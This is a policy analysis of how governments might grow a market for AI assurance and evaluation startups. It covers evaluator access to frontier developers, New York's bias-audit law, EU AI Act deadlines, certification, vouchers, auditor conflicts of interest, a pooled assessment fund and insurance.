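Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI chooses which requests for further access to grant, though Transluce can report what it asked for and didn't get.

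Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Even so, the terms are better than those of November 2025, when outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything.

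### Can new companies get the same access?

The developers choose their evaluators, and they have mostly chosen organisations they already know. METR, for example, has tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Experienced testers are less likely to misread a result or leak a secret, but a new company can't easily gain experience without access to the models.

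New companies may also get worse terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) states that Anthropic approves reports from its newer evaluators, which makes it harder for them to build a reputation for independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) adds that the companies had discussed barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at a rival at the same time. A startup with only one suitable team would then have to choose a single customer and depend on it for most of its income.

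Staffing is another obstacle. Sending six people to a developer for four months, as Apollo is doing, would occupy almost half the staff of an average British firm specialising in AI security. If each person costs £100,000 a year, this would cost the firm £200,000. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing. A non-profit with donors can afford to work without payment more easily than a startup can.

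Contract terms can also stop a startup from turning its work into a product. The sample terms that OpenAI published in 2025 let testers reuse their work for research or teaching, but not commercially. Under terms like these, a startup that developed a better test for deception while working with OpenAI might not be able to sell it to anyone else.

Goodfire's case shows that a startup can get access, but Goodfire is well funded and its tools help OpenAI improve its own training. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. A startup whose tool mainly produces results that reflect badly on the developer may find it harder to get the same access.

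Government money could make the competition fairer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. A public fund could pay new evaluators' salaries while they work inside a developer, and AISI could check their security once on behalf of several developers. In return, the fund could require that startups keep the right to sell any general-purpose tools they develop. This would help only if the developers agreed to admit the new evaluators.

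### Access as a condition of public support

Governments themselves often depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI therefore can't promise a startup access to such models.

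A government has more influence over companies that want something from it. It could require any startup that trains a model on a public supercomputer to let two approved testers examine that model, in an enclave if necessary. A hospital that receives public money to adopt AI could agree to try a monitoring tool for six months. Such conditions would give toolmakers somewhere to test their products at little extra cost, provided the government also paid for the staff time involved.

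These conditions would have much less effect on frontier developers, which can raise enough private money to turn down free computing. Government contracts for their models may give officials more influence, since a department could refuse to buy a model that outsiders hadn't tested. But if the developer still refused outside testing, the department would have to use a worse model or drop the condition. Reliable access to the most capable models would probably require a law that makes outside audits compulsory.

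## Creating buyers through rules, certification and help with costs

Access to models can help a startup build and test its product, but the startup still has to find buyers. DSIT's survey of AI security providers suggested that a lack of customers holds many of them back. A government can create customers by requiring companies to test their AI. It can also help buyers recognise good products, pay part of their costs, or collect money from AI developers and spend it on tests.

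| Measure | Who pays | What a startup gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Companies that build or use AI | Customers who wouldn't otherwise buy, if the government enforces the rule |
| Certification | The startup or its staff, sometimes with a subsidy | A way to show customers that its work is good |
| Vouchers and tax relief | Taxpayers and the customer | More sales, higher prices, or both |
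| A levy on developers | Developers of the most capable models | Testing work that doesn't depend on pleasing one developer |

None of these pays for development, so a startup still needs investors or a grant until it has something to sell.

### New York City's bias-audit law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to help choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias by race and sex, and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

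*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main calculation with software that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is then 0.8 times the men's. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower one and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

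A few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the students and researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if an employer relies entirely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York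 to comply, which may have been good for applicants but created no work for auditors.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because applicants could use them in court. A lawsuit could cost far more than the fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then refused to post it. In the published reports, only nine of 386 figures were below 0.8, although auditors thought many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold.

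### How much business the law created

Gerchick and colleagues continued searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports. Three of the 11 auditors they identified (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) wrote more than half of the reports. Holistic AI, one of the British startups that won a UKRI grant, wrote about nine.

The law therefore brought some startups customers, but not many. At an assumed price of $20,000 per report, the 44 reports would have brought in $880,000 over 16 months. Even if employers hid two audits for every one they published, the total would be only $2.6 million.

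Some employers also seem to have shared audits. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same software, and reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Sharing saves employers money, but it means that many employers may need only a few audits. Some customers also did not come back, although the law requires a new audit every year. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

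Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

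Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But the city refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, saying it lacked the resources. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. An employer that sees a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine would expect to lose $1,000 by ignoring the law, much less than the assumed $20,000 cost of an audit. Hiring a few inspectors might help New York's bias auditors more than grants would.

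The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing industry that made hiring fairer. That seems right, but the law's failure is weaker evidence against rules in general, because New York let employers decide whether they were covered and then rarely checked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. This would work better if employers also had to declare which hiring software they use, since the regulator could then see which audits were missing.

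Seat belts are a more encouraging example. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point belt in 1959, and the company let competitors use the design for free. Britain required manufacturers to fit seat belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Crash tests had shown that the belts worked, and an inspector can easily see whether a car has one, but neither is true yet of most AI tests.

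Even a rule that creates plenty of work may not help startups. One auditor told the institute that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so complicated that the four largest accounting firms had mostly taken over the market. Another interviewee wanted governments to announce mandatory annual audits a couple of years in advance to give smaller firms time to prepare. The Social Market Foundation's 2024 plan included a three-year timetable for much the same reason.

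### The EU AI Act's later deadlines

The EU AI Act could create a much larger market, because it applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* points out. Its strictest general requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Most of the Act was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed several deadlines in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

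The law firm Loyens & Loeff gives the new dates in *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*:

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The labelling rule has the earliest date, so companies that sell watermarks and other authentication tools should be among the first to benefit. The delay to the high-risk rules gives some customers a good reason to wait, though others will still buy early. This can be expensive for startups that help companies comply with those rules. A startup that spends £100,000 a month and hired staff in time for August 2026 may need another £1.6 million to survive until December 2027.

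The EU delayed the rules so that technical standards would be ready before enforcement began. This could eventually help toolmakers, since a startup that builds a product before the standards exist may have to rebuild it. But the delay may also make investors more skeptical when founders tell them that a new law will bring in customers. A government that wants a rule to attract private investment has to keep to its timetable, or at least announce changes much earlier than the EU did.

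The Act may also create more demand for software than for third-party assurance. As adopted in 2024, it lets the developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the required assessment themselves. They might buy a testing tool or record-keeping software, but they don't have to hire an outside auditor. Some American state laws have the same limitation. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, let companies do their own impact assessments. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

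### When a rule creates demand for weak products

An employer that buys an audit only because the law requires one has little reason to pay for a thorough one, which costs more and is more likely to reveal something embarrassing. The market can then grow without giving anyone much protection, particularly if buyers can't judge quality.

New York's audits show how this can happen. In 83% of the 116 audits in the 44 reports, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the figures could be below 0.8 in the most extreme case, where all of these applicants belonged to the group in question. If these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share could be 28%.

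Some auditors used test data instead of real applications, which the law allows if an employer has too few applications. At least one auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores have about the same average for every group, so such an audit can't reveal whether the software is biased.

The World Privacy Forum found faults in 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed, but this is limited evidence about startups' products. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) mainly covered material published by governments and international organisations, including questionnaires and guidance as well as software. The review covered 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so 38% is about seven. The faults included measurement methods that were unsuitable outside their original purpose.

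The UK government cited the figure as evidence that some assurance tools "on the market" are ineffective, but few of the 18 were commercial products. The finding still shows that public bodies can recommend bad methods. This matters because startups seeking subsidies have a reason to build whatever method the government recommends, even if a better one exists.

### Why Britain chose to certify people

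The UK government considered three ways to help buyers recognise good assurance:

| Option | Who or what gets the quality mark | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person with the right skills | Most promising in the near term, but it needs good training courses |
| Process certification | A method, such as a type of bias audit | Slow, expensive and hard to apply to custom-made services |
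| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Useful later, but there are too few standards to judge firms against |

The government drew its evidence on cost from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. A certified process is also hard to change, which is a problem when researchers are still working out how to test AI. The government worried that certifying a method now would suggest that experts agree on it when they don't.

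These are good reasons not to certify processes yet, but certifying people helps startups that sell software much less. A hospital choosing between two monitoring tools needs to know which one catches more faults, and it learns little about that from the qualifications of the makers' staff. The government left certification of AI products out of its review. The new Centre for AI Measurement could help buyers choose if it compared tools and published the results.

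Professional certification is also unlikely before the middle of 2027. The consortium that will prepare it began work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK, the consortium's tasks for the first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that different jobs require, and a list of the information that assurance providers need from clients. The first certificates will probably be for AI auditors.

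### The case for subsidising certification

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that certification will need public support, and suggests subsidies to encourage people to take part. It based its recommendations on 15 interviews with people who work in assurance, standards and training. One interviewee, at a large consulting firm, had asked a supplier to become certified. The process was hard work, but afterwards the supplier could also sell to many of the consulting firm's competitors. A startup with no famous customers could gain a lot from such certification.

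The interviewees also had doubts about certification. One said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to know which ones are evidence of real ability. Experienced auditors may not bother with a certificate because customers already trust them. If only beginners apply, customers could come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience.

A subsidy could pay for experienced auditors to take the exam early on. Paying £2,000 for each of 1,000 auditors would cost £2 million, less than the government pays the National Physical Laboratory each year for the new measurement centre. But the money would be wasted if the exam were too easy. The institute recommends separate certificates for different specialisms, because someone with a general qualification might approve a medical system without understanding how it could harm patients. Two interviewees also wanted regulators to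 be able to act against certified people who do bad work.

### Vouchers and tax relief

The institute also suggests grants to help small companies buy assurance from outside providers. A government could offer these as vouchers that cover part of the price. The companies would choose their own providers, so officials wouldn't have to judge startups' business plans.

Suppose 100 small companies can each buy an audit for £20,000. The audit is worth £25,000 to 40 of them, who would buy it anyway, and only £12,000 to the other 60. If the government gives each company a voucher for half the price, all 100 buy one. The government spends £1 million, or about £16,700 for each of the 60 extra audits. Each extra audit costs £8,000 more to provide than it is worth to the company, so the vouchers make sense only if other people gain more than £8,000 from each one.

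Tax relief would be less effective here. If companies could deduct the cost of an audit from their taxable profits a second time, a company that pays tax at 25% would save another £5,000. That isn't enough to persuade the 60 companies to buy an audit, but the other 40 would claim it, so the government would spend £200,000 and get no extra audits. A company that makes no profit would get nothing unless the government paid the relief in cash. Tax relief is probably better suited to large, profitable companies that already spend on testing and might do somewhat more.

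Either form of help could raise prices instead of sales. The UK government reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, are struggling to find people with the right skills. If auditors are fully booked, 60 new customers will mostly push up fees. The government could avoid this by introducing vouchers gradually while paying for training. It could also restrict vouchers to first-time buyers, which would exclude many companies that would have paid full price anyway.

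Vouchers would suit products with many possible buyers, such as bias audits and monitoring tools for hospitals. They would do little for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Frontier developers can already afford such a test, and a voucher wouldn't give them a reason to want an unfavourable result.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

A testing company that earns £300,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years could lose £1.5 million by writing a harsh report. If it misses a fault, it may lose nothing, because the fault may never cause damage or nobody may trace the damage to the test. Concern for its reputation partly offsets this incentive to be lenient, but only if customers want strict auditors.

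Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of the fraud while earning millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. They point out that AI assessors can have other conflicts of interest. Some of the most qualified people come from AI companies and still own shares in them, and others may hope to work for a company they are assessing.

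Local Law 144 bans auditors from having a financial interest in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. One New York auditor stated in its reports whether a tool had passed, and Gerchick and colleagues found no failures among its published reports. Employers may have chosen not to publish failing reports, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the factories, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors then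 reported more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

### A pooled fund for frontier models

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI. Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time of the proposal, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lowest contribution would roughly match the initial size of the industry's existing AI Safety Fund.

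An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum requirements for assessors, approve their methods, and move them to a different developer after a fixed period so that they don't become too close to one company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

For a startup, the main benefit would be that it could criticise a developer without losing its income. But the fund might become almost the only buyer of tests for frontier models, so a startup whose method it didn't approve would have few other customers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors should have a record of successful red-teaming, which would exclude many new companies. The fund could reserve some of its money for newcomers, who could perhaps work with an experienced assessor.

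The proposal relies on developers joining voluntarily, so a company that disliked its results could stop paying. A government could prevent this by passing a law that requires developers to pay a levy and provide access to their models. The levy would also keep money coming in when public interest in AI safety fell, though the government might be tempted to spend it on something else.

### What insurers can and can't replace

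In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 business owners then set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the testing organisations known as TÜV. Inspection and insurance went together well because boilers usually explode one at a time, so an insurer with thousands of customers could learn which precautions worked and charge careful owners less.

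Insurers could do the same for many ordinary uses of AI. If a shop paid a lower premium because an approved company had tested its chatbot, the discount would work much like a voucher but would cost taxpayers nothing. Since an insurer loses money when a test misses a fault, insurance could replace some public subsidies for these risks, and perhaps some inspections.

Insurance works much less well when many customers can suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. It expects claims of £10 million a year, and an annual premium of £15,000 from each company brings in £15 million. But if all the companies use the same AI model and one fault costs each of them £1 million in the same year, the claims come to £1 billion, or almost 67 years of premiums.

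An insurer can protect itself by limiting how much it will pay on each policy, but it then has no financial reason to prevent damage above that limit. Koivula and Tlaie see this as a serious problem for general-purpose AI, whose risks can be worldwide. They also think that insurance needs strong liability laws, because a developer has little reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for.
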